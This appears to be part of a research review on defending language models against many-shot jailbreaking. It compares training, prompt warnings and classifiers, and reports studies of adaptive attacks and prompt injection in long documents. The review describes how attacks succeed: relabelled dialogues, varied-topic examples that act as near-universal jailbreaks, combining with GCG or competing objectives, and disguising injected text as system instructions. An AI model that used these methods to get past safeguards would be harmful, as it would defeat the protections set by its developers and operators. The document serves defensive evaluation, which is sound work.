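Researchers have tried altered and composed attacks mostly on models with no special defense against many-shot jailbreaking. The published result for the Cautionary Warning Defense covers only standard attacks. Researchers have run adaptive tests more often for other kinds of attack, and those tests have broken trained models, modified prompts and classifiers.

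### Changed formats

Anil and colleagues disguised the invented dialogue on the insult task in three ways: swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them, and replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". Each change moved the intercept but left the slope about the same. The changes seemed to make the attack stronger, possibly because the model's safety training included little text in those formats.

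This is a problem for input sanitization, which forces attackers to use unfamiliar labels. Such labels seemed to help the attacker on Claude 2.0 but made the attack less effective on Llama 3.1 8B. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the Llama model was too small to follow the relabeled conversation. If so, larger models will behave more like Claude. Operators should test sanitization on their own models before relying on it.

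The unchanged slope suggests that a model learns from the examples at the same speed whatever the speakers are called, so training it to refuse only after genuine turn markers could leave it vulnerable to attacks in other formats. Ackerman and Panickssery's training with invented markers also worked against random ones, but the test attacks were dialogues with labeled speakers, much like those used in training.

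Warnings don't depend on turn markers, so there is no obvious reason why changing the labels would make them fail. A classifier that relies on the content of the answers should also work, but one that relies mainly on alternating turns could miss the attack.

It is unclear whether the translation test covers attacks in other languages. Anil and colleagues describe translating only the labels in the conference paper, but translating the dialogues in their April 2024 version. If they translated only the labels, the result is not evidence about attacks written entirely in another language, which would be a harder test for a classifier trained mostly on English.

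### Changed topics

An attacker may not be able to write examples on the topic they care about. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon, for instance, may have no correct answers to put in the prompt. Anil and colleagues therefore tested whether examples on other topics would work when the target requests were deceptive.

Examples drawn only from the discrimination category failed, but examples drawn from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception itself. Anil and colleagues saw the same pattern in most of the other categories they tested, and variety also mattered in their separate run on HarmBench. They suggest that a long and varied enough prompt could become a "universal" jailbreak, one that works for any request.

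The Bayesian account offers a plausible explanation. A series of discriminatory answers is evidence of an assistant that discriminates, while harmful answers on many subjects are evidence of an assistant that will help with anything.

Training data therefore need to include attacks whose examples are on a different topic from the final question. A model trained only on attacks with matching topics may learn to refuse only those. It may then remain vulnerable to attackers who lack the dangerous knowledge and so use examples on other topics, and these attackers learn the most from a successful attack.

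How well a classifier detects a varied attack depends on how many kinds of harm it covers. A general classifier should detect one easily, because the prompt contains many kinds of explicit harm. For a specialized classifier, such as one of Google's probes for cyberattack requests, only the final question might be relevant, and it would come after a long stretch of text on other subjects. That would bring back the dilution problem, unless the classifier were applied only to the answer.

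Neither Anthropic's warnings nor SafeEnd's refusal refers to the topic of the attack, so there is no clear reason why changing the topic would make them fail. Sanitization doesn't address topics either.

### Composed attacks

Anil and colleagues also combined many-shot jailbreaking with two other attacks. One, known as competing objectives, sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. Adding this attack made harmful answers to requests about illegal or regulated goods more likely at every prompt length they tested.

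The other attack was GCG, which uses a machine-optimized string of characters. Finding the string requires the model's gradients, so an attacker cannot run the method directly on a closed model. The string made a harmful answer far more likely when the prompt contained no examples, but had much less effect in longer prompts. Anil and colleagues suspect that the string works only in certain positions in the prompt, and each added example moves it. They didn't optimize a string for the combined attack, so a stronger combination may exist.

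Combining attacks is most damaging to a defense that only raises the intercept. In the invented example from earlier, the attack needed 64 shots before training doubled C and 256 afterward. If a second jailbreak halves C, the attacker needs only 64 shots again. A defender therefore cannot tell how many extra shots the training forces an attacker to use without knowing which other jailbreaks still work on the model.

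Flattening the slope should give better protection. If the slope α is zero, adding shots doesn't help the attacker, and the composed attack is only as strong as the second jailbreak would be with a single shot. This assumes that the slope stays flat when the second jailbreak is present. Ackerman and Panickssery measured their slopes on the plain attack, so their results can't confirm this assumption.

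The only result for a composed attack on a reasoning model comes from Zaremba and colleagues, who used past-tense questions. The result is hard to interpret because some of those questions may have legitimate answers.

Adding a second jailbreak doesn't remove the harmful dialogues from the prompt, so a classifier should still find the prompt easy to detect unless the second jailbreak is designed to fool it. The second jailbreak can interfere more directly with a warning, because it may contain instructions that contradict the warning.

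### Gaps in the many-shot tests

The table shows how each defense has performed against altered many-shot attacks. A dash means the main studies of the defense give no clear result, though other researchers may have run the test.

| Defense | Changed format | Different topic | Second jailbreak | Attack aimed at the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training, Claude 2.0 | Intercept moves, slope stays | Varied examples work, narrow ones fail | One helps at every length, one has mixed effects | – |
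| Training on many-shot attacks, Claude | – | – | – | – |
| Training with invented markers, Llama 3.1 8B | At most 3% succeed | – | – | – |
| Longer reasoning, o1 models | – | – | Up to 25% succeed | o1-mini far more vulnerable than o1-preview |
| Sanitization alone, Llama 3.1 8B | At most 1% succeed on harmful requests, 54–73% on insults | – | – | – |
| In-Context Defense | – | – | – | – |
| Cautionary Warning Defense | – | – | – | – |
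| SafeEnd | – | – | – | – |
| Llama Guard 2 as input classifier | – | – | – | Attack gets past it; retraining largely closes such gaps |

The three defenses that add text to the prompt have no results in any column. Two of them, the Cautionary Warning Defense and SafeEnd, have the largest published reductions on harmful requests. Training has a little more evidence, but only for changed formats and on one small model.

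### Attackers who know the defense

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest adaptive evaluation, testing 12 published defenses that include trained models, modified prompts and classifiers. The original papers reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them. None of the defenses was designed for many-shot jailbreaking. Some target jailbreaks, but most target prompt injection, where the attacker is a third party rather than the user.

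The researchers used automated methods that repeatedly propose an attack, measure how well it works and improve it. One used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, another evolved a population of prompts, and a third used gradients. They chose the method they expected to work best against each defense and set no tight limit on computing power. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defenses by hand. The automated attacks had the following success rates.

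| Defense | What it does | Adaptive success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off the text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds text optimized to block known jailbreaks | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against prompt injection | 100% |
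| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify the input | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies the input | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the model | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defense |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret | Bypassed in every case |

The defenses looked much stronger against fixed attacks. The attacks included in AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

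Nasr and colleagues used different tasks and attacks for different defenses, so the rates can't be used to rank them. The closest comparison is between RPO, which changes the prompt, and Circuit Breakers, which trains the model, because they tested both on harmful requests from HarmBench. Both failed almost completely, so the result favors neither approach.

Prompt Sandwiching failed even though it puts trusted text after the attack, the position that worked so well for SafeEnd, so a late position isn't enough by itself. Repeating the user's request reminds the model of its task, but this doesn't help when the attack presents its own goal as part of that task. A warning or refusal addresses the harmful request more directly, so defenses that use one won't necessarily fail in the same way.

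Most of the successful attacks on models trained against prompt injection disguised the attacker's text as instructions from the system. Many-shot jailbreaking also depends on confusion about who wrote what. Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalize. They say that only training that searches for new attacks as it goes has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it searches over. Ackerman and Panickssery's training didn't search for new attacks, so their tuned model may be vulnerable to an attacker who does.

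The automated search for attacks on the classifiers had access to whether each attempt was flagged and how confident the classifier was. A commercial service can hide the confidence score, which should slow the search. But human participants still found 123 successful attacks on the classifiers in the strictest setting, where information was hidden from them. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded on every case.

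The MELON result gives a rough idea of how much knowing the defense helps an attacker. An attacker with no explicit knowledge of it succeeded 76% of the time, and one who knew the paper and the implementation succeeded 95% of the time. Secrecy helped, but not nearly enough to make the defense safe. An operator using SafeEnd's published refusal wouldn't have the benefit of secrecy.

These results show that determined attackers can break the defenses, but the defenses may still be useful. Nasr and colleagues consider classifiers worthwhile because they are easy to add and stop less sophisticated attacks. An adaptive attacker may also abandon the long many-shot dialogue and use another jailbreak. A defense built specifically for many-shot jailbreaking succeeds if the examples no longer give the attacker an advantage, even if the model has other weaknesses.

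Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers defenses under fixed attacks and then under adaptive ones. It then covers adversarial fine-tuning, an adaptive evaluation of Gemini 2.5, and combinations of adversarial training with other defenses. Repeating this sequence with many-shot attacks would show whether Anthropic's warnings still help a model that has already had training like Ackerman and Panickssery's.

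### Indirect evidence from long documents

Research on prompt injection also offers some evidence about defenses in long inputs, but the attack differs from many-shot jailbreaking. In prompt injection, the attacker usually adds a short passage to a long, otherwise harmless document, and the user is the victim. The model should ignore the passage and finish the user's task. In many-shot jailbreaking, the user is the attacker, most of the prompt can be harmful, and the model should refuse. A longer document makes an injection harder to find, while a longer many-shot attack gives the model more harmful examples.

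Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, tested defenses on papers for peer review, résumés, code changes and email threads that ran from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The default attack was a passage written as if it came from someone in authority. The table compares average success rates on these documents with those on three benchmarks with much shorter inputs.

| Defense | Open-Prompt-Injection | InjecAgent | AgentDojo | LongPIBench |
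|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 61% | 28% | 98% |
| Protective instruction | 59% | 61% | 27% | 98% |
| Request repeated after the document | 61% | 62% | 28% | 96% |
| PromptLocate (finds and removes the injection) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| MetaSecAlign 8B (trained model) | 0% | 1% | 0% | 78% |

The trained model lost most of its advantage on the long documents, which is evidence that the protection from training can fail to carry over to longer inputs. The added instructions hardly worked even on the short benchmarks, so the comparison is weaker evidence that length makes such warnings fail.

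Length may not explain the whole difference. Liu and colleagues say the comparison uses the same attack throughout, a combination of several older techniques. But the averages for LongPIBench match their results for the authority attack, which was generally stronger. The tasks also differ. In separate tests, Liu and colleagues found that adding harmless text had an effect, but those tests don't show why.

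The baseline for the defense tests is uncertain too. Liu and colleagues name Llama 3.1 8B as the model, but the undefended success rates under attack match the ones they report elsewhere for Qwen3-8B on all four tasks. The rates without an attack match Llama's. The mismatch matters most for email, where the undefended rate is 97% in the defense test but 70% in the earlier results for Llama. MetaSecAlign's 40% on email is a large improvement over the first figure but a moderate one over the second. On papers and résumés, the attack success rate is 100% for both undefended models and for MetaSecAlign.

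Newer models also have this weakness. Without a defense, the authority attack succeeded 61% of the time on average against GPT-5.6 and 98% against Qwen3.5-9B.

Most of the classifiers tested in LongPIBench either missed the injections or flagged harmless documents. Prompt Guard 2 missed at most 5% of attacks on any task but flagged 41% to 95% of the harmless documents. PIShield flagged none of the harmless documents but missed 13% to 85% of the attacks. Like the long-prompt tests of Google's probes, these results are more relevant to attacks that contain mostly harmless text than to plain many-shot jailbreaking.

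A second study, *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026), examined reminders more closely. It tested defenses for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, using 694 questions, each with a short passage and an expanded version averaging about 4,000 words. The paper's own defense, also called MINE, keeps only the passages most relevant to the question.

They tested the defenses against five fixed attacks and one adaptive attack that they designed to get past MINE. The success rates on Llama 3.1 70B were as follows.

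| Defense | Fixed attacks, short | Fixed attacks, long | Adaptive attack, short | Adaptive attack, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.49% | 75.53% | 90.20% | 98.85% |
| Reminder before the document | 43.14% | 81.44% | 61.10% | 98.27% |
| Warning about malicious content | 51.10% | 80.35% | 80.12% | 97.98% |
| Request repeated after the document | 29.39% | 25.47% | 16.28% | 39.77% |
| MINE | 0.55% | 0.43% | 4.76% | 23.20% |

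The reminder lowered the adaptive attack's success rate by 29 percentage points on short inputs and by less than one point on long ones. The researchers aimed that attack at MINE, so an attacker who targeted the reminder might succeed even more often.

Phan and colleagues attribute the drop in protection to dilution, since the reminder makes up a smaller share of a longer prompt. Their results with fixed attacks support this explanation on only one of three models. On Llama 3.1 70B, the reminder helped with short inputs and made matters slightly worse with long ones. On Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 30B, it made little difference at either length.

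One of the fixed attacks most closely resembles many-shot jailbreaking because it used invented turns between a user and an assistant. On Llama 3.1 70B, this attack succeeded about 97% of the time without a defense, on both short and long inputs. The reminder reduced that rate to 22.77% on short inputs but only to 89.19% on long ones. The long inputs averaged only about 4,900 tokens, the length of roughly 14 shots in Anthropic's attacks, so a reminder can lose most of its effect well before a prompt reaches many-shot length.

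Repeating the request after the document worked much better than putting a reminder before it, which fits the effect of position in the SafeEnd tests. But repeating the request gave almost no protection in LongPIBench, which used a smaller model and an attack that tried to influence the user's task instead of replacing it.

Operators can't directly copy either of the better prompt changes, which repeat the user's request or keep only the text most relevant to it. In a many-shot attack, the user's request is the harmful one, so both changes would help the attacker. Classifiers, however, benefit from this difference between the two attacks. In Phan and colleagues' tests, a trained detector reduced the adaptive attack's success to zero, but it removed so much of the document that the model answered only 23.20% of the users' questions correctly on long inputs. When the whole prompt is an attack,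 the operator can block it because there is no innocent question to answer.

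## What training and prompt modification cost

Most people who send long prompts are not attacking the model, but a defense can still make it refuse their harmless requests, answer less well or take longer. The developer also has to build the defense and keep it working as models change.

Chen and colleagues compared these costs on Llama 3.1 8B. They also designed SafeEnd, one of the defenses they compared.

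| Defense | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | Average ability score | Training time | Added time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 33.9 | – | – |
| MTSA (training) | Not reported | 31.3 | 5.5 hours | – |
| MUSE (training) | 28.0% | 32.1 | 4.2 hours | – |
| In-Context Defense | Not reported | 33.2 | – | 0.3 seconds |
| SafeEnd | 9.2% | 33.6 | – | 0.05 seconds |

The paper gives no average score for the In-Context Defense, so the 33.2 is the mean of its seven separate scores.

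SafeEnd compares well with MTSA and MUSE, but those are broader defenses. Training aimed only at many-shot jailbreaking could have fewer drawbacks, and Ackerman and Panickssery's tests on the same Llama model suggest that it does.

### Harmless requests refused

MUSE roughly tripled Llama's refusals on XSTest, the set of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. On OKTest, which uses everyday questions, Llama's refusals rose from 8.0% to 17.0% with MUSE and to 8.4% with SafeEnd. On Qwen2.5 7B, MUSE raised refusals from 19.3% to 25.6% on XSTest and from 1.6% to 11.6% on OKTest. SafeEnd noticeably increased refusals only for Qwen on OKTest, where they doubled but remained low at 3.2%.

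Training against attacks doesn't have to make a model overcautious. Ackerman and Panickssery sampled 400 prompts from OR-Bench, another over-refusal test: 200 harmless prompts that models often mistake for harmful ones, and 200 that a model should refuse. After their training, the model refused significantly fewer of the harmless prompts and slightly more of the harmful ones, though the latter difference could be chance.

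The improvement may come from the insult examples in the training data, which end with a polite answer to a harmless question. Judging by the published ranges of shots, more than half of the attack examples were insult examples. They trained the model to ignore the earlier bad replies and still answer, whereas a dataset of only refusals could train it to refuse whenever a conversation looks hostile.

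OR-Bench and XSTest consist of short, separate questions, but a defense against many-shot jailbreaking seems most likely to interfere with harmless requests in long prompts, such as a content moderator's request to summarize a hundred abusive messages. The insult tests come closest to this, since a harmless question follows 48 insulting replies. In these tests, the judges rated at least 97% of the tuned model's answers appropriate. However, Ackerman and Panickssery asked the judges only whether an answer went against normal safety training, so a needless refusal could still have been rated appropriate.

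### Ordinary ability lost

The average ability score covers seven tests of mathematics, science, conversation and work with long documents. It understates losses in conversation because MT-Bench, which tests conversation, has a ten-point scale, while the other tests have much larger scales. Relative to the undefended score on each test, MTSA lost 4% to 12%, MUSE 3% to 8%, and SafeEnd less than 2%.

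SafeEnd probably makes models perform slightly worse. Chen and colleagues ran the seven tests on four models, and all 28 scores were lower with SafeEnd than without it, by at most 0.7 points. If the added example had no effect, some scores should have risen by chance.

The two long-document tests, Loong and LongBench v2, are the most relevant to a defense that operates on long prompts. Llama did poorly on both without any defense, so its scores had little room to fall. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about twice as high. SafeEnd lowered their scores by 0.2 to 0.7 points, and the In-Context Defense lowered them by 0.8 to 1.3.

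Ackerman and Panickssery found no significant change on MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers in two-turn conversations. The average score was 7.85 before training and 7.73 after, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 0.57 points to a gain of 0.33. The test was therefore too small to rule out a loss of 0.5 points, the size of MUSE's loss on the same benchmark.

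A more sensitive comparison did find a difference. The researchers showed the two judges from the attack tests pairs of answers, one from the tuned model and one from the untuned model, and asked which was more appropriate. They showed each pair once in each order. In long, friendly conversations, the judges preferred the untuned model 52% to 59% of the time and the tuned model 18% to 23%. In conversations where the right answer was a refusal, they preferred the tuned model more often, although one of the four results was not statistically significant.

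When the tuned model refused, it gave more specific responses and tried harder to help. Its ordinary answers had fewer lists and less explanation. Some users might like that, but it was an unintended side effect. It probably came from the ordinary conversations in the training data, which were drawn from only two datasets. Ackerman and Panickssery expect a larger and more varied set to reduce the effect. When the judges rated answers one at a time, they found the two models' answers equally appropriate.

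### Learning from harmless examples

Users often give a model examples of the format or style they want, so a defense that caused the model to ignore examples would make it less useful. Ackerman and Panickssery used a parity task to test whether tuning had this effect. Each example paired 16 ones and zeros with a matching sequence of 16 "evens" and "odds". The prompt contained no instructions, so the model had to work out the rule from the examples. With 1 to 64 examples, the tuned model performed almost exactly as well as the untuned one.

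The parity task resembles the number sequences that the researchers added to the training data to protect the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt. It is a weaker test of whether the model can still follow examples of tone or character, which are closer to what it was trained to resist. If a novelist supplied twenty replies from an abusive character and asked for the next one, the tuned model might be too polite to write it. The published tests don't include requests like this.

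Anil and colleagues found that after their targeted training, adding examples of harmless answers no longer made another harmless answer more probable. This could be a more serious loss, depending on how probable that answer already was.

Suppose the NLL of a harmless answer is 280 after one example and 250 after 30. If training lowers it to 245 regardless of the number of examples, the model does better with one example than it used to do with 30, and the user has lost nothing. If training instead raises it to 290 regardless of the number of examples, the examples no longer help and the answer is less probable than before.

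Anthropic's supervised training seems to fit the harmless case, since Anil and colleagues say the model had already learned what harmless answers look like.

The reinforcement learning results are harder to interpret because the slope went to zero while the NLL of the harmless answers rose. If the rise reflects only the change of style mentioned earlier, the model's own answers could be just as good as before. But users who supply examples often want a particular wording, and the change could still make the answers worse for them.

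Both results concern ordinary helpful answers, which a chat model can give without any examples, so they don't show whether the trained models could still learn an unusual format or a new task from the prompt. Little in Anthropic's supervised data required the model to learn from the examples, because the correct final answer was harmless whatever they contained. Ackerman and Panickssery trained their model on number sequences that did require this, which may be why it still did well on the parity task.

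### The missing test of Anthropic's warnings

Anil and colleagues did not measure how the Cautionary Warning Defense affected the model's usefulness. They first wanted to find out whether any change to the prompt could stop the attack, and left usefulness to future work.

The warning could plausibly cause over-refusal because it invites the model to refuse. Its statement that the question may be harmless should limit this, but the effect could vary between models. Anthropic wrote the text for Claude 2.0, and a more cautious model might respond to it by refusing harmless questions.

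SafeEnd's results on long documents are not a good substitute for this test, because SafeEnd doesn't include an instruction to be suspicious of the user's question.

An operator could measure the effect by sending the same harmless long prompts with and without the warning and counting the refusals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a small rise in the true refusal rate, such as from 1% to 2%, a test with separate groups would need about 2,300 prompts in each.

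Even an increase that small would cause 10,000 extra refusals if an operator added the warning to a million harmless prompts. That is about as many as the classifier in the earlier example, with its 1% false alarm rate, would cause if the operator blocked every prompt it flagged.

### Time and tokens per request

Anthropic's two warnings contain 73 words, or roughly 90 tokens. SafeEnd's question and refusal contain 16 words, or about 20 tokens. Either adds little to a long prompt. The warnings would lengthen the average Claude.ai input in Sharma and colleagues' study by less than 0.5%, whereas the two classifiers in that study added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. But the warnings would nearly triple the length of a 50-token input.

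Chen and colleagues measured how much time the defenses added on attacks with 64 shots. The In-Context Defense added only 0.3 seconds, though it was slower than SafeEnd because it inserted ten refusals instead of one. A filter that first measures the improbability of the prompt's text added about 0.9 seconds, and a method that has the model write and rank five answers added about 7.5 seconds.

The position of the added text also affects how much computation it requires. A server can process fixed text at the start of every prompt once and reuse the result. It has to process text after the user's question again for each request, because the result depends on everything before it. Refusals therefore add the least computation at the start of the prompt, where they gave the least protection in the SafeEnd tests. Only 20 tokens are involved, so the saving is unlikely to justify moving them there.

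### How the balance changes with volume

Training takes computing time once for each model, while a prompt change takes a little on every request. If training takes T seconds and the prompt change adds t seconds to each request, the two use the same amount of time after

n = T / t

requests. MTSA's 5.5 hours equal 19,800 seconds, so SafeEnd would use as much time after 396,000 requests. The table extends the comparison to services of different sizes.

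| Requests per model | MTSA | MUSE | SafeEnd | In-Context Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.5 hours | 4.2 hours | 8 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 1 million | 5.5 hours | 4.2 hours | 14 hours | 83 hours |
| 100 million | 5.5 hours | 4.2 hours | 1,389 hours | 8,333 hours |

These rough figures are based on the assumptions that an hour of training costs the same as an hour of answering requests, that every request is as long as a 64-shot attack, and that the server handles requests one at a time. Training may cost more per hour because it may need more or better processors. Each request would cost less on a server that handles many together.

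Counting tokens gives a similar result for Ackerman and Panickssery's training. Their roughly 4,000 examples contained at most 33 million tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading one, so the training would take at most as much computation as reading 98 million tokens. Anthropic's warnings would add that many tokens over about 1.1 million requests.

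A large service would pass that number quickly, so training uses less computation at high volume. But the prompt change remains a small share of the service's total computation, because the computation needed to answer requests grows at the same rate. Few operators would choose between the defenses based on computation alone.

Training happens once, but any loss of quality it causes also continues for as long as the model is used. Suppose that 1% of a million requests resemble the questions in XSTest. At the rates measured on Llama, MUSE would cause about 1,900 extra refusals and SafeEnd about 20. Ackerman and Panickssery's training mostly left ordinary answers as good as they were.

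### Work to build and update

The training run can need little hardware. Ackerman and Panickssery trained their model on a single H100, a data-center processor. Most of the work is preparing the data and checking the result. A developer needs attack examples, good final answers to replace the bad ones, and enough ordinary conversation to preserve the model's other abilities. Because training can change any of the model's behavior, the developer also has to test abilities unrelated to jailbreaks. Ackerman and Panickssery recommend further testing before a frontier developer adopts their method, particularly because of the change in style.

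A developer has to repeat the training for each new model. This adds less work if the developer includes the attack examples in the model's regular safety training, as Ackerman and Panickssery intend for their method. The developer can reuse much of the data but has to rerun the tests.

Prompt changes are easier to move between models than training is. Chen and colleagues used the same 16 words on every model, whereas MTSA and MUSE required separate training for Llama and Qwen. But Chen and colleagues caution that the added example may interact with an application's own formatting or system prompt. A company with many products built on one model might therefore have to test a prompt change in each product.

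The work of training grows mainly with the number of models, while the work of changing prompts grows mainly with the number of products. A developer whose model runs in thousands of other companies' products can spread the cost of training across all of them. A company that has one product and switches models every few months would do better to maintain a short piece of prompt text and a good set of tests.

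## Why developers combine the defenses or choose one

The choice of defense depends first on which parts of the system a company controls.

| | Train the model | Change the prompt | Add a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that serves its own model | Yes | Yes | Yes, including probes |
| Business that builds on another company's API | Only if the provider offers fine-tuning | Yes, in its own product | Yes, on text going in and out |
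| Publisher of open weights | Yes, before release | Can only recommend it | Can only recommend it |
| Company that hosts an open model | Yes | Yes | Yes, including probes |

A developer that serves its own model can use every defense, but some cover more of its traffic than others. In the model reports on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) gives test results for its chat application, claude.ai, with a standing system prompt, and for its API with no added instructions. Attackers need API access for the plain form of many-shot jailbreaking, so a warning placed only in the claude.ai prompt would not reach these attackers. Anthropic could add the warning to API requests too, but that would change prompts its customers wrote and tested. Training applies in both settings, and a classifier on Anthropic's servers can too.

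A business that builds on the API needs to protect only its own product. It can change the product's prompts and filter its text, which may be enough to keep the product from insulting customers. Only the provider can defend against someone who opens a separate API account and attacks the model directly.

Training is the only one of these defenses that a publisher of open weights can include in the download, but later fine-tuning can undo it, even by accident. If a shop fine-tunes an open model on its customer-service records, the loss measures only how well the model reproduces those records, so nothing preserves the weights that made it refuse many-shot attacks. In Arora and colleagues' small models, light fine-tuning suppressed a behavior but left it largely intact underneath, so a little more fine-tuning could presumably bring it back. The shop could reduce the risk by mixing attack examples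 and refusals into its data, but it would still need to repeat the many-shot tests afterward.

### What developers report

In their 2024 announcement, Anil and colleagues treated training and prompt-based methods as alternatives and said they were watching for variations of the attack that might evade detection. Anthropic's later documents describe several defenses working together.

Keeping some defenses outside the model lets a developer apply different restrictions to different users with the same weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, that have identical weights. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them for vetted users. If the restrictions were part of the weights, Anthropic would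 have to train and test two models.

The safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt also improved the model's handling of harmful requests, both in single exchanges and in longer conversations. But such instructions don't always help. Anthropic found that Claude Haiku 4.5 responded appropriately throughout 93% of long conversations about elections on the API, but only 87% on claude.ai. For its successor, Haiku 5.5, the figures were 99% and 98%. The claude.ai prompt serves many purposes, so these results don't show what a warning written for many-shot jailbreaking would do.

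The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists no separate many-shot test in its contents, although its tests of jailbreaks and long conversations could include many-shot attacks. Its summary gives no success rate by number of shots, so the summary doesn't show whether the 2024 results still hold for current Claude models.

Meta included many-shot jailbreaking in Llama 3.1's safety training. It also publishes two classifiers, Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, that anyone hosting a model can add. OpenAI publishes a classifier called gpt-oss-safeguard. Google DeepMind's work on Gemini includes probes and adversarial training.

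### How much a second defense adds

Suppose that 25% of attacks succeed with training alone and 10% succeed with a warning alone. If the two defenses fail independently, 0.25 × 0.10, or 2.5%, of attacks succeed when both are used. If every attack that gets past the warning also gets past the training, 10% still succeed, which is no better than using the warning alone.

| | Independent failures | Overlapping failures |
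|---|---|---|
| Both defenses would stop the attack | 675 | 750 |
| Only the warning would stop it | 225 | 150 |
| Only the training would stop it | 75 | 0 |
| Neither would stop it | 25 | 100 |

In general,

P(both fail) = P(training fails) × P(warning fails | training fails).

The last term, the warning's failure rate on attacks that training doesn't stop, is 10% in the independent case and 40% in the overlapping one.

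The two defenses' failures can overlap simply because some attacks are harder to stop than others. Suppose that a fifth of the attacks phrase the final question in an innocent-sounding way. Training fails on 85% of these and 10% of the rest, while the warning fails on 42% and 2%. The overall failure rates are still 25% and 10%. Even if the failures are independent within each group, 7.3% of attacks get past both defenses, nearly three times the 2.5% expected from multiplying the overall rates. An attacker who discovered this would use only the innocent-sounding questions and succeed about 36% of the time.

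Training and a warning are likely to share weaknesses because both rely on the same model to recognize a harmful request. If the model misreads a question, telling it to reflect may not help. A very long prompt might also weaken both defenses. Even a separate classifier could miss the same harmful requests as the model if the same developer trained both on the same definition of harm.

The multiplication also assumes that the warning works as well on the trained model as on the untrained one. In Ackerman and Panickssery's results, tuning and sanitization each stopped nearly all the attacks with harmful requests when used alone, so we can't tell from their results how well the two combine.

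Developers can measure how much two defenses' weaknesses overlap by testing the second defense on attacks that get past the first. For jailbreaks in general, Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the first generation of classifiers missed about 5% of the attacks that would have succeeded against Claude's own training. This figure already reflects any weaknesses the classifiers and the training shared on those test attacks.

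Combining defenses can also increase false alarms. If two classifiers each wrongly block 1% of harmless prompts, together they block between 1% and 2%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Ideally, they would flag the same harmless prompts but miss different attacks.

### CASCADE

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested combinations drawn from 15 defenses: classifiers that check the prompt, changes to the prompt, and classifiers that check the answer. They believe it is the first systematic study of such combinations. They didn't test training, and none of their 19 attacks was many-shot jailbreaking. Their results therefore show how prompt changes and classifiers combine, but not what either adds to a model trained against many-shot jailbreaking.

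The researchers first tried the attacks on six undefended models and chose five effective attacks. They then set aside the defenses that most damaged ordinary answers and tested the rest on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, two older models that are easy to attack. They tried each attack a fixed number of times, from 5 to 80, on each of 100 harmful requests, and counted a request as jailbroken if any attempt succeeded. To measure usefulness, they had a language model compare answers to ordinary questions with a reference model's answers.

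The table gives the average relative reduction in attack success. The two input classifiers are Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard unless the table names others. The two output classifiers are Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, and the third, where one is used, is GuardReasoner.

| Defense | Reduction in attack success | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reminder | 18.1% | −6.7% |
| Two input classifiers | 82.3% | −7.0% |
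| Two output classifiers | 83.7% | −7.4% |
| Input classifiers and self-reminder | 85.6% | −8.1% |
| Self-reminder and two output classifiers | 83.7% | −9.2% |
| Input classifiers and two output classifiers | 94.6% | −7.8% |
| Input classifiers and three output classifiers | 95.9% | −8.2% |
| Input classifiers, self-reminder and three output classifiers | 97.4% | −9.2% |
| The same, with WildGuard replacing gpt-oss-safeguard | 98.2% | −14.3% |

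Classifying both the prompt and the answer worked much better than classifying either alone, and reduced usefulness only slightly more. Adding the self-reminder to two output classifiers brought no average gain and made ordinary answers worse. In the last row, gaining another 0.8 points of protection reduced usefulness by about 5 points.

These averages combine some opposite effects. Adding the self-reminder to the input classifiers and three output classifiers reduced the success rate of SequentialBreak, which hides a request in a template such as a question bank, from 19% to 5% on Vicuna and from 15% to 6% on GPT-3.5. But the success rate of ReNeLLM, which uses a language model to write its prompts, rose from 1% to 5% on Vicuna and from 1% to 7% on GPT-3.5. Some of that rise may be chance. ReNeLLM's success rate on Vicuna also appeared to rise from 91% to 94% when Prompt Guard 2 was used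 alone. A filter that only blocks prompts can't make an attack succeed more often, so differences of about three points are probably noise. Luo and Han also note that changing a prompt may affect how an output classifier behaves.

The same experiments include both independent and overlapping failures. The next table shows the attack success rates with two input classifiers, two output classifiers, and all four. The "Expected" column is the product of the first two rates.

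| Attack and model | Input only | Output only | Expected | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SequentialBreak, Vicuna | 19% | 56% | 10.6% | 20% |
| SequentialBreak, GPT-3.5 | 21% | 55% | 11.6% | 16% |
| ReNeLLM, Vicuna | 48% | 11% | 5.3% | 4% |
| ReNeLLM, GPT-3.5 | 50% | 9% | 4.5% | 4% |

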